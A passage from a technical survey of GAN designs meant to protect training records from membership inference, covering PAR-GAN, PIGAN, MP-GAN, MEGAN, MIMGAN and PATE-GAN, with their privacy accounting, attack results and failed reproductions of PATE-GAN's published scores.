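Mukherjee and colleagues expect that mixing the generators makes black-box attacks harder, but they did not test this, and Shateri and colleagues list the choice of sampling method as an open question. The advice to hold back some of the generator-discriminator pairs has stronger support, because it keeps an attacker from comparing discriminators. It also withholds the only discriminators that trained directly on those pairs' parts of the data.

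## Later GANs that penalise signs of membership

Between 2021 and 2023, four groups published five designs meant to protect training records better than privGAN, or with fewer drawbacks. Each removes or replaces part of privGAN: the extra generators, the split data, or the attacker that guesses which generator made a sample. None has a differential privacy guarantee.

### PAR-GAN: one generator, several discriminators

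Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PAR-GAN*, split the training data into N separate parts and give each part its own discriminator, as privGAN does, but they train a single generator against all of them. There is no privacy discriminator. The aim is to narrow the generalisation gap, the difference between a discriminator's average score on training records and on unseen ones. In its simplest form the design adds no new loss term and only sums the plain GAN's value function over the parts:

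$$\min_G \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}[\log D_i(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D_i(G(z)))]\Big\}$$

PAR-GAN's loss is privGAN's fit loss with all the generators forced to be identical, so PAR-GAN is the limit that privGAN approaches as λ grows, and it has the same weakness. If all the records are different, the ideal generator resamples the whole training set evenly. With the data split into N parts, the ideal discriminator for each part then gives its own records a score of N/(N+1), which is ½ for a plain GAN, ⅔ for two parts and ⅚ for five. In theory, splitting the data into more parts therefore raises the score each discriminator gives the records it trained on.

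Chen, Wang and colleagues report better generalisation and less leakage on simulated data and several popular datasets. Arefin (2024) got less encouraging results in *MGMD-GAN* after running PAR-GAN's public code on MNIST for 1,500 epochs, once with the logarithms above and once with the Wasserstein loss, which uses raw scores instead. Arefin's MGMD-GAN trains several generator-discriminator pairs on separate data, without privGAN's built-in attacker. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

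| Model | Attack on discriminators, log loss | Attack on discriminators, Wasserstein | Attack on generators, log loss | Attack on generators, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-GAN, 2 parts | 84% | 57% | 80% | 66% |
| PAR-GAN, 5 parts | 72% | 56% | 66% | 72% |
| MGMD-GAN, 2 parts | 72% | 56% | 65% | 69% |
| MGMD-GAN, 5 parts | 67% | 56% | 69% | 71% |

With the training data split into two parts and the log loss, PAR-GAN's discriminators scored most training images near 1 and most unseen images near 0. The choice of loss affected the discriminator attack more than the number of parts did. The loss Arefin gives for MGMD-GAN does not link the generator-discriminator pairs, so it amounts to training several GANs separately. MGMD-GAN still leaked less than PAR-GAN in five of the eight comparisons. Arefin did not test a plain GAN, so the results don't show how much PAR-GAN helps compared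 with no defence. Arefin also did not report the variation between runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

### PIGAN: one generator that knows which part it is imitating

Hassanzadeh and Tillman keep a single generator and a single discriminator. Their PIGAN (Private Information-Theoretic GAN) still assigns every record to one of N parts, but the part number c is now just an extra input to both networks, so all the records train the same weights. The added penalty is the mutual information between a generated sample and c, which measures how much the sample gives away about c and is zero when the two are independent:

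$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,c)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(z,c),c))] + \lambda\, I(G(z,c);c)$$

Nobody can compute that quantity directly for images, so a classifier Q estimates it by guessing c from the sample. Q has the same role as privGAN's privacy discriminator. Hassanzadeh and Tillman prove that the penalty equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs for the different values of c, so the ideal PIGAN objective is the same as privGAN's up to constants. The earlier result about privGAN therefore also applies to PIGAN. With networks of unlimited capacity, a generator that produces only training records does at least as well on this objective as any other.

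Yet PIGAN and privGAN behave differently in training. With λ = 0, PIGAN leaked almost as much as a plain GAN, while privGAN leaked far less because of its split data. On Fashion-MNIST, PIGAN needed λ = 5 to bring the white-box attack down to 17.7%, about the level privGAN reached with λ = 0.01. Since the two objectives are practically the same, this five-hundredfold difference in λ means that most of the protection depends on how the networks train, not on the formula.

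At those matched settings, a classifier trained on PIGAN's images was 81.7% accurate, about two points better than one trained on privGAN's. On CIFAR-10 the lead was about four points, but attacks on PIGAN were slightly more accurate there (26.2% against 23.8%), and their accuracy varied by seven or eight points between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, PIGAN has only a third more parameters than a plain GAN, and far fewer than privGAN.

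The gains are much smaller against the Monte Carlo attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack picked the right set of images 73.5% of the time with no penalty, 70.0% at λ = 1 and 68.3% at λ = 5, though the last figure varied by about 11 points between runs. Using more parts didn't reliably help. At λ = 1, the white-box attack's accuracy fell from 28.8% with two parts to 18.5% with three, then rose to between 21% and 23% with four to six.

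### MP-GAN: an attacker that reads the discriminator

privGAN and PIGAN penalise a stand-in for membership, namely which part of the data a sample resembles. MP-GAN, by Ha and colleagues, goes after membership itself. The owner sets aside about a tenth of the records as a reference set, and an extra network M learns to tell training records from reference records. Instead of the images, M reads Q(x), the activations of the discriminator's third hidden layer when the discriminator processes record x. Its value function is

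$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log(1-M(Q(x)))] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log M(Q(x))] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\log M(Q(x))]$$

M maximises U by labelling training and generated samples "members" and reference records "non-members". The generator and the discriminator each add λU to the loss they minimise. The discriminator therefore learns to respond to training records as it would to records it never trained on. The last term gives the generator a direct signal too, and it affects image quality. The images were most useful at α = 0.25 and least useful at α = 1, where the term disappears.

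Ha and colleagues show that at the ideal solution the activations Q(x) follow the same distribution for training, reference and generated samples. The discriminator computes its final score from Q(x) alone, so the scores would match too. The result doesn't extend to the layers before Q. Ha and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't guarantee matching distributions for other real samples, because the training process never has access to them.

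They tested it under conditions that are hard for a defender, with 200 training images and 20 reference images from each of three collections. At λ = 10, their three attacks, which used the discriminator's score, its activations and the generator's reconstructions, did about as well as guessing. privGAN, PAR-GAN and the differentially private GANs in the comparison trained on all 220 images. On MNIST, when each of these GANs was producing its most useful images, the score attack was right more than 70% of the time. When their training was stopped early enough to keep that attack near 60%, classifiers trained on their images were right less than 40% of the time.

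Ha and colleagues also tried to show that MP-GAN ignores details of individual records. They added a small white square to the training images but not to the reference images, and the square hardly ever appeared in the output. However, M can detect a difference between two whole groups far more easily than a detail peculiar to one image. The comparison on faces is closer to the real problem. MP-GAN's reconstructions kept the overall face shape and gender of training photographs but lost glasses, wrinkles and bandanas.

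A 20-image reference set is also so small that M may learn to recognise those images instead of learning what an outsider looks like. The reference records need protection too, because they affect the finished GAN through M's signal to the other two networks.

### MEGAN and MIMGAN: changing what the generator aims for

Shateri and colleagues start from the discriminator's scores. They measure how much the scores of members and non-members overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

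$$\rho = \int \sqrt{p(s\mid\text{member})\;p(s\mid\text{non-member})}\;ds$$

which is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they never overlap. If members and non-members are equally likely, an attacker who has only the scores can be right at most ½ + ½√(1−ρ²) of the time. For a plain GAN on MNIST, ρ was 0.86, which caps that attacker at about 76%. For their first defence it was 0.99, a cap of 57%. These limits hold only for the measured scores of one model, and an attacker who uses anything besides the scores isn't bound by them.

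That defence, MEGAN (maximum entropy GAN), needs no extra network. A plain generator tries to make the discriminator score its samples as real. MEGAN's generator tries to leave the discriminator undecided, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad p = D(G(z))$$

which is lowest when every score is exactly ½. Shateri and colleagues justify this with Fano's inequality, which links uncertainty to error rates, but the version they use gives a lower bound on the error of (H − 1)/log 2. H, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, is never more than one bit, so that bound is never above zero and says nothing. A sharper form for two outcomes does support the idea that more uncertainty forces more errors. Even so, the ideal MEGAN generator reproduces the training distribution exactly, as a plain GAN's does, so with a finite training set it would still copy the records.

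MIMGAN (mutual information minimisation GAN) adds a network A that is trained to predict a real training record from a generated sample, as a Gaussian distribution over possible images. A penalty of λ times A's log-likelihood discourages the generator from producing samples that help A. But the training algorithm pairs each generated sample with a randomly chosen training record, so the sample contains no information about that record. The best A can do is ignore the sample and predict the average record, and in that case the penalty no longer depends on the generator. Any effect must come from A being imperfect during training.

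Both defences nevertheless did very well against the white-box attack:

| Dataset | Guessing | Plain GAN | MEGAN | MIMGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 59.2% | 12.1% | 13.0% (λ = 100) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 44.5% | 12.2% | 11.4% (λ = 100) |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 36.4% | 21.2% | 21.8% (λ = 20) |
| Anime faces | 20% | 48.5% | 22.3% | 21.8% (λ = 100) |

Images from MEGAN and MIMGAN also remain useful for training classifiers. On MNIST, classifiers trained on them were right 94% and 93% of the time, respectively, and on Fashion-MNIST both reached about 77–78%. All four results are within four percentage points of the plain GAN's and at least ten points above privGAN's at λ = 10. MEGAN has as many parameters as a plain GAN, while MIMGAN has slightly more than privGAN.

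Two things weaken these results. First, a plain GAN's leakage depends heavily on its discriminator. In a separate MNIST test without any defence, Shateri and colleagues cut the white-box attack's success from 60% to 32% just by using a smaller discriminator. Second, both of their attacks use discriminator scores, which MEGAN's loss directly controls. They left out attacks on the generator because they considered most of them little better than guessing, but in earlier tests the Monte Carlo attack did much better than guessing on unprotected GANs.

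The only check on the MIMGAN and MEGAN generators was a memorisation ratio, which compares how close generated samples are to the training set with how close unseen real records are. A higher ratio means more copying. MIMGAN lowered the ratio on all four datasets at its strongest setting. MEGAN lowered it on three, but on the anime faces it rose from 0.762 to 0.777, even though the white-box attack's success fell almost to chance.

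### Does splitting the data fail on small training sets?

Shateri and colleagues call privGAN and PAR-GAN unsuitable for small training sets because both have to divide the data. Ha and colleagues explain that each of the N discriminators is trained on only 1/N of the records and so overfits them more easily.

| Training set | No split | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 images, as in the MP-GAN tests | 220 | 110 | 55 | about 27 |
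| A tenth of Labeled Faces in the Wild | about 1,320 | 660 | 330 | 165 |
| A tenth of CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 750 |

Hassanzadeh and Tillman used batches of 128, and 220 images are too few to split into two parts that each fill a batch. MP-GAN's discriminator uses 200 of the 220 images, and the discriminators of PIGAN, MEGAN and MIMGAN use all of them.

The attack results only partly support the criticism. In the 220-image test, splitting failed to protect the records, but the plain GAN also leaked badly, so the test doesn't show that splitting increased the leakage. With 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the white-box attack's success against privGAN fell to chance as N rose from two to eight, even though each discriminator then had only 750 images. In Arefin's test, PAR-GAN's discriminators also leaked less with five parts than with two.

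The under-training that Hassanzadeh and Tillman suspected in privGAN probably explains the difference. Over 500 epochs with batches of 128, a single discriminator trained on 6,000 images gets about 23,000 updates, while eight discriminators that split those images get about 2,900 each. The smaller parts are easier to overfit, but each discriminator has far fewer updates in which to do so.

A fair test would vary the dataset size and N while holding the number of updates fixed, but the retests mostly fixed the number of epochs. The criticism looks right for a few hundred records, but with several thousand, splitting the data harms the images more than it helps the attacks. When Hassanzadeh and Tillman trained PIGAN on only three-quarters of the Fashion-MNIST training data, it matched privGAN trained on all of it in white-box attack accuracy (about 12%) and classifier accuracy (77% against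 76%). privGAN still did better against the Monte Carlo attack, at 57% to PIGAN's 62%.

### No proven limit, and attacks from the same years

A general theorem about GANs doesn't make up for the missing guarantees. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* proves, under some assumptions, that n samples from a GAN trained on m records satisfy a weak form of differential privacy, with a δ that grows in proportion to n/m. A useful δ has to be below 1/m, so the theorem covers at most a handful of samples, far fewer than a synthetic dataset as large as the original. For the same number of samples, δ is larger when the training set is smaller.

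Each group also tested its defence mainly against the attacks it was designed to stop, but attackers can use other signals. *An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* describes an attack that needs only the published generator. The attacker freezes the generator as the second half of an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and trains the first half on generated samples. The records that the auto-encoder rebuilds most accurately are the likely members. On GANs without privacy protection, the attack was on average 19% more accurate than similar earlier attacks, and it worked best when the training set was small.

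Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute-Based Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses on GANs*, look for overfitted attributes instead of copied images. A generator that never reproduces a person's whole photograph may still reproduce the nose in one sample and the hair in another. Several such matches together suggest that the photograph was in the training data. The attack targets GANs such as StyleGAN, which control visual attributes separately, and does not need the discriminator. MEGAN's loss acts on the discriminator's overall score and has no term for single attributes.

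*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) tested attacks on generators of tabular data and found that no single attack was best across all models and datasets. It also found that combined attacks did better overall and that defences aimed at one type of attack were insufficient.

No independent test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used such methods against PAR-GAN, MP-GAN, PIGAN, MEGAN or MIMGAN. The closest is *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025), which attacks GANs and diffusion models trained with DP-SGD. Its attacker trains shadow models on separate MNIST images, records how they score their own members and non-members, and trains a classifier on those scores to attack the target. An attacker could apply the same procedure to MEGAN by training several MEGANs on known records and learning whatever small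 differences between members and non-members remain around a score of ½.

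## PATE-GAN: a discriminator trained on noisy votes

Unlike privGAN and its successors, PATE-GAN has a differential privacy (DP) guarantee. *PATE-GAN* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) obtains it by adapting PATE, an existing method for training private classifiers, to a GAN's two competing networks.

### PATE: a classifier taught by vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) for an owner who wants to publish a classifier trained on sensitive records. The owner splits the records into separate parts and trains an ordinary classifier, called a teacher, on each part. To label a new example x, every teacher picks a class. Writing $n_j(x)$ for the number of teachers that pick class j, the owner adds noise to each count and releases only the winner:

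$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \{\, n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\lambda) \,\}$$

Lap(1/λ) is a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a typical size of 1/λ. A larger λ therefore means less noise and weaker privacy. (Papernot and colleagues call this parameter γ. It has nothing to do with the λ in privGAN.)

Each record belongs to only one part, so adding or removing a record can change only one teacher. In the worst case, that teacher switches its vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. The switch hardly matters if the winning class leads by a hundred votes, but it would decide a tie, and the noise is there to hide it. Papernot and colleagues show that each released label satisfies (2λ, 0)-DP.

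The owner can't publish the teachers, which trained without any protection and may have memorised records. The teachers also can't keep answering the public's queries by vote, because each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. PATE therefore trains a student classifier on public, unlabelled examples, a few of which the teachers label by noisy vote. The owner publishes only the student, and people can query it or inspect its parameters without using up any more of the budget.

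On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on 240 images each. The teachers averaged 84% accuracy individually, but their noisy vote was 93% accurate at λ = 0.05. The student had 9,000 unlabelled images and received teacher labels for only 100 of them. It reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the data without privacy. The student used a GAN to learn from its unlabelled images, but that GAN was trained only on public data.

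PATE adds noise to the teachers' predictions, whereas DP-SGD adds it at every training step. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, classifies the two methods by this difference. One benefit of PATE's approach is that the teachers can be any kind of model.

### The PATE-GAN loop

PATE depends on public examples that resemble the private ones, and a hospital with rare patients may have none. In PATE-GAN, the generator supplies the examples. The teachers become discriminators with two classes to choose from, real and generated. The owner first splits the dataset into k separate parts, one for each teacher discriminator, and then repeats the following round until the budget runs out:

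1. The generator produces a batch of samples. Each teacher takes a training step, learning to tell these samples from a batch of real records in its own part. This step repeats five times.
2. The generator produces a new batch of 64 samples. The teachers vote on each one, and the noisy vote gives it a label, 1 for real or 0 for generated.
3. The student discriminator takes a training step on those samples and labels. Steps 2 and 3 also repeat five times, so one round uses 5 × 64 = 320 labels.
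4. The generator takes one step, moving in the direction that makes the student score its samples as more real.

If $\hat u_j$ is a generated sample and $r_j$ its noisy label, the student S minimises

$$-\sum_j \big[\, r_j \log S(\hat u_j) + (1-r_j)\log(1-S(\hat u_j)) \,\big]$$

and the generator minimises $\sum_j \log(1 - S(G(z_j)))$, as in a plain GAN.

PATE-GAN needs the student because a generator learns from gradients, and the teachers' votes don't provide any. A label of 0 shows that the teachers rejected a sample, but not which way to change it. The student learns a smooth score from many of these labels, and the generator can use the gradient of that score to work out how to change its samples.

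A well-trained teacher, like the best discriminator in a plain GAN, scores a sample above ½ and votes "real" when similar samples are more common in the teacher's data than in the generator's output. Each vote is therefore one bit that indicates whether the generator should produce more such samples.

### Why the generator is private

The teachers are not private, because they train on real records without noise. An attacker who obtained them could run the white-box attack of Hayes and colleagues on each one. The privacy guarantee covers only the noisy labels released from the teachers.

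Suppose two datasets differ in one patient's record. The first round starts from the same randomly initialized generator in both cases, so the teachers vote on the same samples, and all but one of them cast the same votes. The labels therefore have nearly the same probabilities under either dataset. In the next round, the generator depends on the labels released so far. If those labels are the same in both cases, the generator and its new samples are also the same, and again only one teacher can differ. The privacy losses of the labels can therefore be added up, even though each round depends on the earlier ones.

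The student's parameters depend only on the generated samples, the noisy labels and random numbers independent of the real data. The generator's parameters depend only on the student and more random numbers. By the post-processing rule, both have the same privacy guarantee as the labels, and so does any amount of synthetic data. The owner can therefore publish the generator and the student together.

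The privacy argument fails if a record reaches two teachers, if anything apart from the labels passes from the real data to the student or the generator, or if the data owner miscalculates the privacy loss from the labels. Even simple data preparation can break it. For example, rescaling a column by its highest value in the real data gives the generator information that has not passed through a noisy vote.

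### What each label costs

PATE-GAN tracks privacy as PATE does, with the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under one dataset and its probability under a neighbouring dataset. For each whole number l, the accountant keeps a bound α(l) on the l-th moment, log E[exp(l × privacy loss)]. Moments from successive labels add up.

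Two bounds are available for each label, and the accountant takes the smaller. The simple one follows from the (2λ, 0)-DP guarantee and holds however the teachers vote:

$$\alpha(l) \le 2\lambda^2\, l(l+1)$$

The other rewards agreement. If nearly all the teachers pick the same answer, one vote can hardly affect the result, so releasing it reveals very little. This bound needs the probability q that the noise overturns the majority. For two classes separated by a gap of $|n_0 - n_1|$ votes,

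$$q = \frac{2 + \lambda\cdot\text{gap}}{4\exp(\lambda\cdot\text{gap})}$$

The formula comes from the noise on the two counts. The majority loses when the difference between the two noise terms, measured in units of 1/λ, exceeds t = λ·gap. That difference has density $(1+|x|)/(4e^{|x|})$, and integrating it from t upwards gives $(2+t)/(4e^t)$. At a gap of zero, q is ½, as it should be for a tie. The second bound is then

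$$\alpha(l) \le \log\Big[(1-q)\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-e^{2\lambda}q}\Big)^{l} + q\,e^{2\lambda l}\Big]$$

Papernot and colleagues proved it for $q < (e^{2\lambda}-1)/(e^{4\lambda}-1)$, a condition that excludes votes close to a tie.

After all the labels, the accountant converts the total into a privacy budget:

$$\varepsilon = \min_l \frac{\alpha_{\text{total}}(l) + \log(1/\delta)}{l}$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε is at most exp(α(l) − lε). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = (α(l) + log(1/δ))/l.

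For PATE on MNIST, the general bound would give ε ≈ 5.80 for 100 labels, and taking the teachers' agreement into account lowers it to 2.04. But this lower ε depends on how the teachers voted, so it is itself computed from private data. Papernot and colleagues warn that the owner should not reveal it directly, and describe a way to add noise to it.

These formulas require a noise scale of 1/λ. The PATE-GAN paper's text uses λ for the scale, but its accounting uses λ for the inverse. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) identifies this as one of several errors in the analysis.

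### A worked example at ε = 1

The largest dataset in the original experiments holds 284,807 credit card transactions. Jordon and colleagues used one teacher for every 1,000 records, or 285 teachers for this dataset. They did not state λ, but two widely used later implementations set it to 0.001, so the noise on each count is typically about 1,000 votes.

If all 285 teachers agree, λ·gap is 0.285, and

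$$q = \frac{2.285}{4 \times 1.330} = 0.43$$

The noise therefore overturns a unanimous vote 43% of the time.

The general bound for one label at l = 24 is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 24 × 25 = 0.0012. The bound that tightens when teachers agree is 0.041 even for a unanimous vote, about 34 times as large, so the accountant never uses it. Each label therefore adds 0.0012 to the total, however the teachers vote. After 10,000 labels the total is 12, and with δ = 10⁻⁵ the conversion gives ε = (12 + 11.51)/24 = 0.98. ε reaches its limit of 1 after about 10,400 labels.

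At 320 labels a round, that is enough for 32 generator updates. The published loop checks the budget only between rounds, so with ε at 0.992 after 32 updates, it would start a thirty-third and finish at 1.007. For comparison, a GAN trained on 6,000 images in the privGAN experiments got about 23,000 updates.

Each label also carries little information. If 200 samples of the same kind each get a label and the teachers agree on all of them, the majority of the noisy labels is right about 97% of the time. The budget of 10,400 labels is enough for about fifty such majority votes, which have to describe the joint distribution of 30 columns.

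A larger λ gives less noisy labels but fewer of them, because the general bound grows with λ². The table shows how many labels the privacy budget allows with 285 teachers at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, first if the vote is always evenly split, then if it is always unanimous.

| λ | Noise overturns a unanimous vote | Labels, votes evenly split | Labels, votes unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 43% | 10,400 | 10,400 |
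| 0.005 | 21% | 416 | 416 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 104 | 217 |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 26 | 825 |

When λ is below 0.01, agreement among the teachers doesn't reduce the privacy budget each label uses. Above 0.01, agreement reduces that use a lot. At PATE's setting of 0.05, the budget would cover about 385,000 labels if the teachers were unanimous, but only ten if their votes were evenly split. PATE could use that setting because it needed only 100 labels and its teachers usually agreed, with the winning digit leading by more than 60% of the votes on average.

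A GAN can't rely on such agreement among the teachers. As the generator improves, its samples become harder to tell from real records, and at the theoretical optimum no discriminator can tell them apart. The votes are then as close to a tie as possible and use the most privacy budget. Early in training the teachers do agree, but mostly by labeling every sample fake, and the student learns little from a batch with only one label.

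### More teachers or better teachers

The number of teachers, k, does not appear in the general bound. When teachers agree, adding more of them widens the gap between the vote counts, so the same noise is less likely to change the result. Alternatively, doubling k lets the owner halve λ, which leaves q unchanged for a unanimous vote and cuts the privacy loss per label to a quarter, but each teacher then has half as many records to learn from.

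In the credit card data this problem is acute, because only 492 of the transactions are frauds.

| Records per teacher | Teachers | Unanimous vote overturned at λ = 0.001 | Average number of frauds per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 57 | 49% | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 43% | 1.7 |
| 500 | 570 | 36% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2,848 | 7% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 5,696 | 0.6% | 0.1 |

If the records are split at random, about 18% of teachers with 1,000 records each would get no fraud cases. With 100 records each, a large majority would get none and would vote on fraudulent samples without having trained on a real one. PATE's results on MNIST show that a vote can make up for weak teachers, but the MNIST digits are about equally common, while a fraud detector has to learn a rare class. Jordon and colleagues found that one teacher per 1,000 records worked best.

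### A student that never sees real data

The discriminator in a plain GAN trains on real records, so its feedback can move the generator toward them. PATE-GAN's student discriminator trains only on the generator's samples, so it learns nothing about regions the generator doesn't reach.

Suppose the generator starts out producing transactions that look nothing like real ones, and all the teachers vote "fake" on every sample. Without noise, the student would learn to score everything as fake, and a constant score gives the generator no direction to move in. With 285 teachers and λ = 0.001, the noise would randomly turn 43% of the labels to "real", and the student could do no better than score every sample 0.43. If all the teachers voted "real" instead, that score would be 0.57, so the student can only learn scores between 0.43 and 0.57.

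The design therefore relies on a generator that produces at least a few realistic samples from the start, so that the votes differ from one region to another. Long, Wang and colleagues call this PATE-GAN's key limitation in *G-PATE* (2021), which proposes a design without a student discriminator. An earlier version of that work, *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* (Long, Lin and colleagues, 2019), answers the defence that a generator could in theory cover the whole space of possible records by arguing that a generator cannot both converge and cover the whole space.

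The difficulty should be worse for images than for tables. Random values in a table with a few columns will sometimes resemble a real record, but random pixels practically never look like a face. Mukherjee and colleagues compared privGAN with PATE-GAN, using five teachers and values of λ between 0.01 and 50, and could not get PATE-GAN to produce recognisable images at any value. They also found no published example of PATE-GAN generating images. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because that range includes nearly noise-free votes whether λ is the noise scale or its inverse.

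Youssef and Woźniak (2026), in *PATE-TabTransGAN*, kept PATE-GAN's training loop but replaced the student with a Transformer, a network that can relate every column of a table to every other. In the scores they quote for PATE-GAN, at ε between 2 and 3, classifiers trained on its synthetic data did no better than guessing, with a mean AUROC of 0.50 on census records, 0.46 on heart disease data and 0.49 on cervical cancer data. Their version scored 0.65, 0.68 and 0.55 on the same datasets.

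Youssef and Woźniak credit the Transformer for the difference, but they also changed the generator and the type of noise, and they copied the PATE-GAN scores from a 2022 paper on another generator instead of running PATE-GAN. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the Transformer. The new student still trains only on generated samples.

The change of noise comes from *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), which replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are rarer. It also introduced aggregators that use part of the privacy budget to check which questions are worth answering, because when the teachers disagree, their label is likely to be wrong and to use more of the budget. Youssef and Woźniak adopted Gaussian noise because they found the Laplace accounting numerically unstable when the vote is close.

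PATE-GAN's formula for votes with a clear majority has the form of PATE's bound for Laplace noise. The proof of that bound requires a guarantee with δ = 0, which Gaussian noise does not provide. With a noise standard deviation of 40 and a majority 100 votes above half, the label's true privacy loss at moment order l = 9 is about twice what the formula gives. The reported privacy budgets may therefore be too low.

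### The original results

Jordon and colleagues tested PATE-GAN on six tabular datasets, four of them public, with δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained twelve types of classifier on the synthetic data and tested them on real records. The classifiers included logistic regression, naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network. The table gives the paper's mean AUROC over all twelve for PATE-GAN and DPGAN at ε = 1.

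| Dataset | Task | Records | Columns | PATE-GAN | DPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Credit | Detect card fraud | 284,807 | 30 | 0.874 | 0.858 |
| Kaggle Cervical Cancer | Predict biopsy result | 858 | 36 | 0.911 | 0.870 |
| UCI ISOLET | Tell spoken vowels from consonants | 7,797 | 618 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| UCI Epileptic Seizure | Detect a seizure | 11,500 | 179 | 0.768 | 0.672 |

PATE-GAN was ahead on all four datasets, by 0.016 on the credit data and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the two with the most columns. On the credit data, classifiers trained on real records scored 0.944, which was 0.07 higher than those trained on PATE-GAN's synthetic data. Jordon and colleagues also proposed judging synthetic data by whether algorithms rank in the same order on it as on the real data. If they do, researchers could choose a method, or hold a competition, without seeing a real record. Jordon and colleagues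 report that PATE-GAN consistently beat the best earlier method on this test too.

The results on the smaller datasets are hard to explain given the privacy accounting. One teacher per 1,000 records gives about eight teachers for ISOLET, eleven or twelve for the seizure data and fewer than one for the cervical cancer data. With twelve teachers and λ = 0.001, the noise overturns a unanimous vote 49.7% of the time, so the labels are almost random. Lowering that to 10% would require λ = 0.2, and ε = 1 would then allow only two labels. Many more teachers would help, but each would have only a few dozen records with several hundred columns.

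The evaluation code that the original team released in 2021 makes 25 synthetic datasets and keeps the best score for each classifier. If the published scores were chosen this way, they overstate what an owner who releases a single dataset can expect. Picking the best dataset by its score on real records would also use private information that the privacy budget doesn't count. Ganev and colleagues ran six public implementations on the four public datasets, and none reproduced the published performance.

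## What happened when PATE-GAN was reproduced and audited

PATE-GAN's designers claimed that classifiers can learn from its synthetic data and that a DP guarantee protects the training records. Ganev and colleagues tested both claims on six public implementations in a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

Members of the original team wrote three of the six implementations: a first release in 2019, a second in 2021, and a version in synthcity, a library for comparing generators of synthetic data. The other three come from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI, and SmartNoise, the synthetic data library of the OpenDP project. Synthcity and SmartNoise each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

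### Usefulness

For each implementation and dataset, Ganev and colleagues trained five models at ε = 1, drew five synthetic datasets from each, and trained the twelve types of classifier on all 25. They took each classifier's best score, as the 2021 release does. They kept most of the implementations' own settings but used one teacher per 1,000 records, or one per 5,000 on the credit card data to save computing time. The table gives the mean AUROC over the twelve classifiers.

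| Source of training data | Credit card fraud | Cervical cancer | ISOLET | Epileptic seizure | Average change from published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.818 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.810 | |
| PATE-GAN as published | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.640 | 0.768 | |
| 2019 release | 0.500 | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.687 | −24.6% |
| 2021 release | 0.500 | 0.874 | 0.586 | 0.619 | −50.8% |
| synthcity | 0.517 | 0.858 | 0.629 | 0.717 | −33.8% |
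| Turing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.743 | −77.4% |
| Borealis | 0.630 | 0.943 | 0.622 | 0.673 | −27.5% |
| SmartNoise | 0.736 | 0.803 | 0.615 | 0.696 | −26.9% |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the percentage losses are calculated only on the part of the score above 0.5. Where an implementation beat the published score, the averages instead calculate the gain on the whole AUROC, which makes it look smaller. If gains were calculated the same way as losses, the 2019 release would average about 3% above the published results, entirely because of its high score on ISOLET. The other five implementations would still be 26% to 77% below. The 2019 release has no teachers, so its scores are little evidence of how PATE-GAN performs.

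The credit card data, the main example in the original paper, gave the worst results. The published score is 0.8737, and the six implementations scored between 0.50 and 0.74. For three of them, all twelve classifiers scored exactly 0.5000. A classifier gets that score when it rates all transactions the same, so the synthetic data probably contained no frauds to learn from. Borealis and SmartNoise did better but unevenly. With Borealis's data, logistic regression scored 0.872 and a random forest 0.508.

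Part of the gap may come from differences in how the classifiers were evaluated. Classifiers trained on the real transactions scored 0.944 in the original paper but 0.818 in the reproduction, which is lower than the published score for synthetic data. Ganev and colleagues point to their smaller test set (20% of the records instead of about 50%) and to their rescaling of the columns using only the training records.

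Some of the better-looking scores are also doubtful. On the seizure data, SmartNoise scored 0.627 with two teachers, one per 5,000 records. The noise on each vote count was about 1,000 votes, so the labels were effectively random and the generator can't have learned anything from them. Yet the score was not far below the 0.696 that SmartNoise reached with eleven teachers. Keeping the best of 25 scores is a likely cause, since even a useless generator will sometimes produce a dataset that trains a classifier to do better than chance.

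A larger privacy budget (ε) should also have helped, because it allows more labels. On the seizure data, synthcity was the only implementation with teachers that improved steadily as ε rose. Borealis and SmartNoise peaked at ε = 1 and then declined to about 0.6, and the 2021 release fell towards chance.

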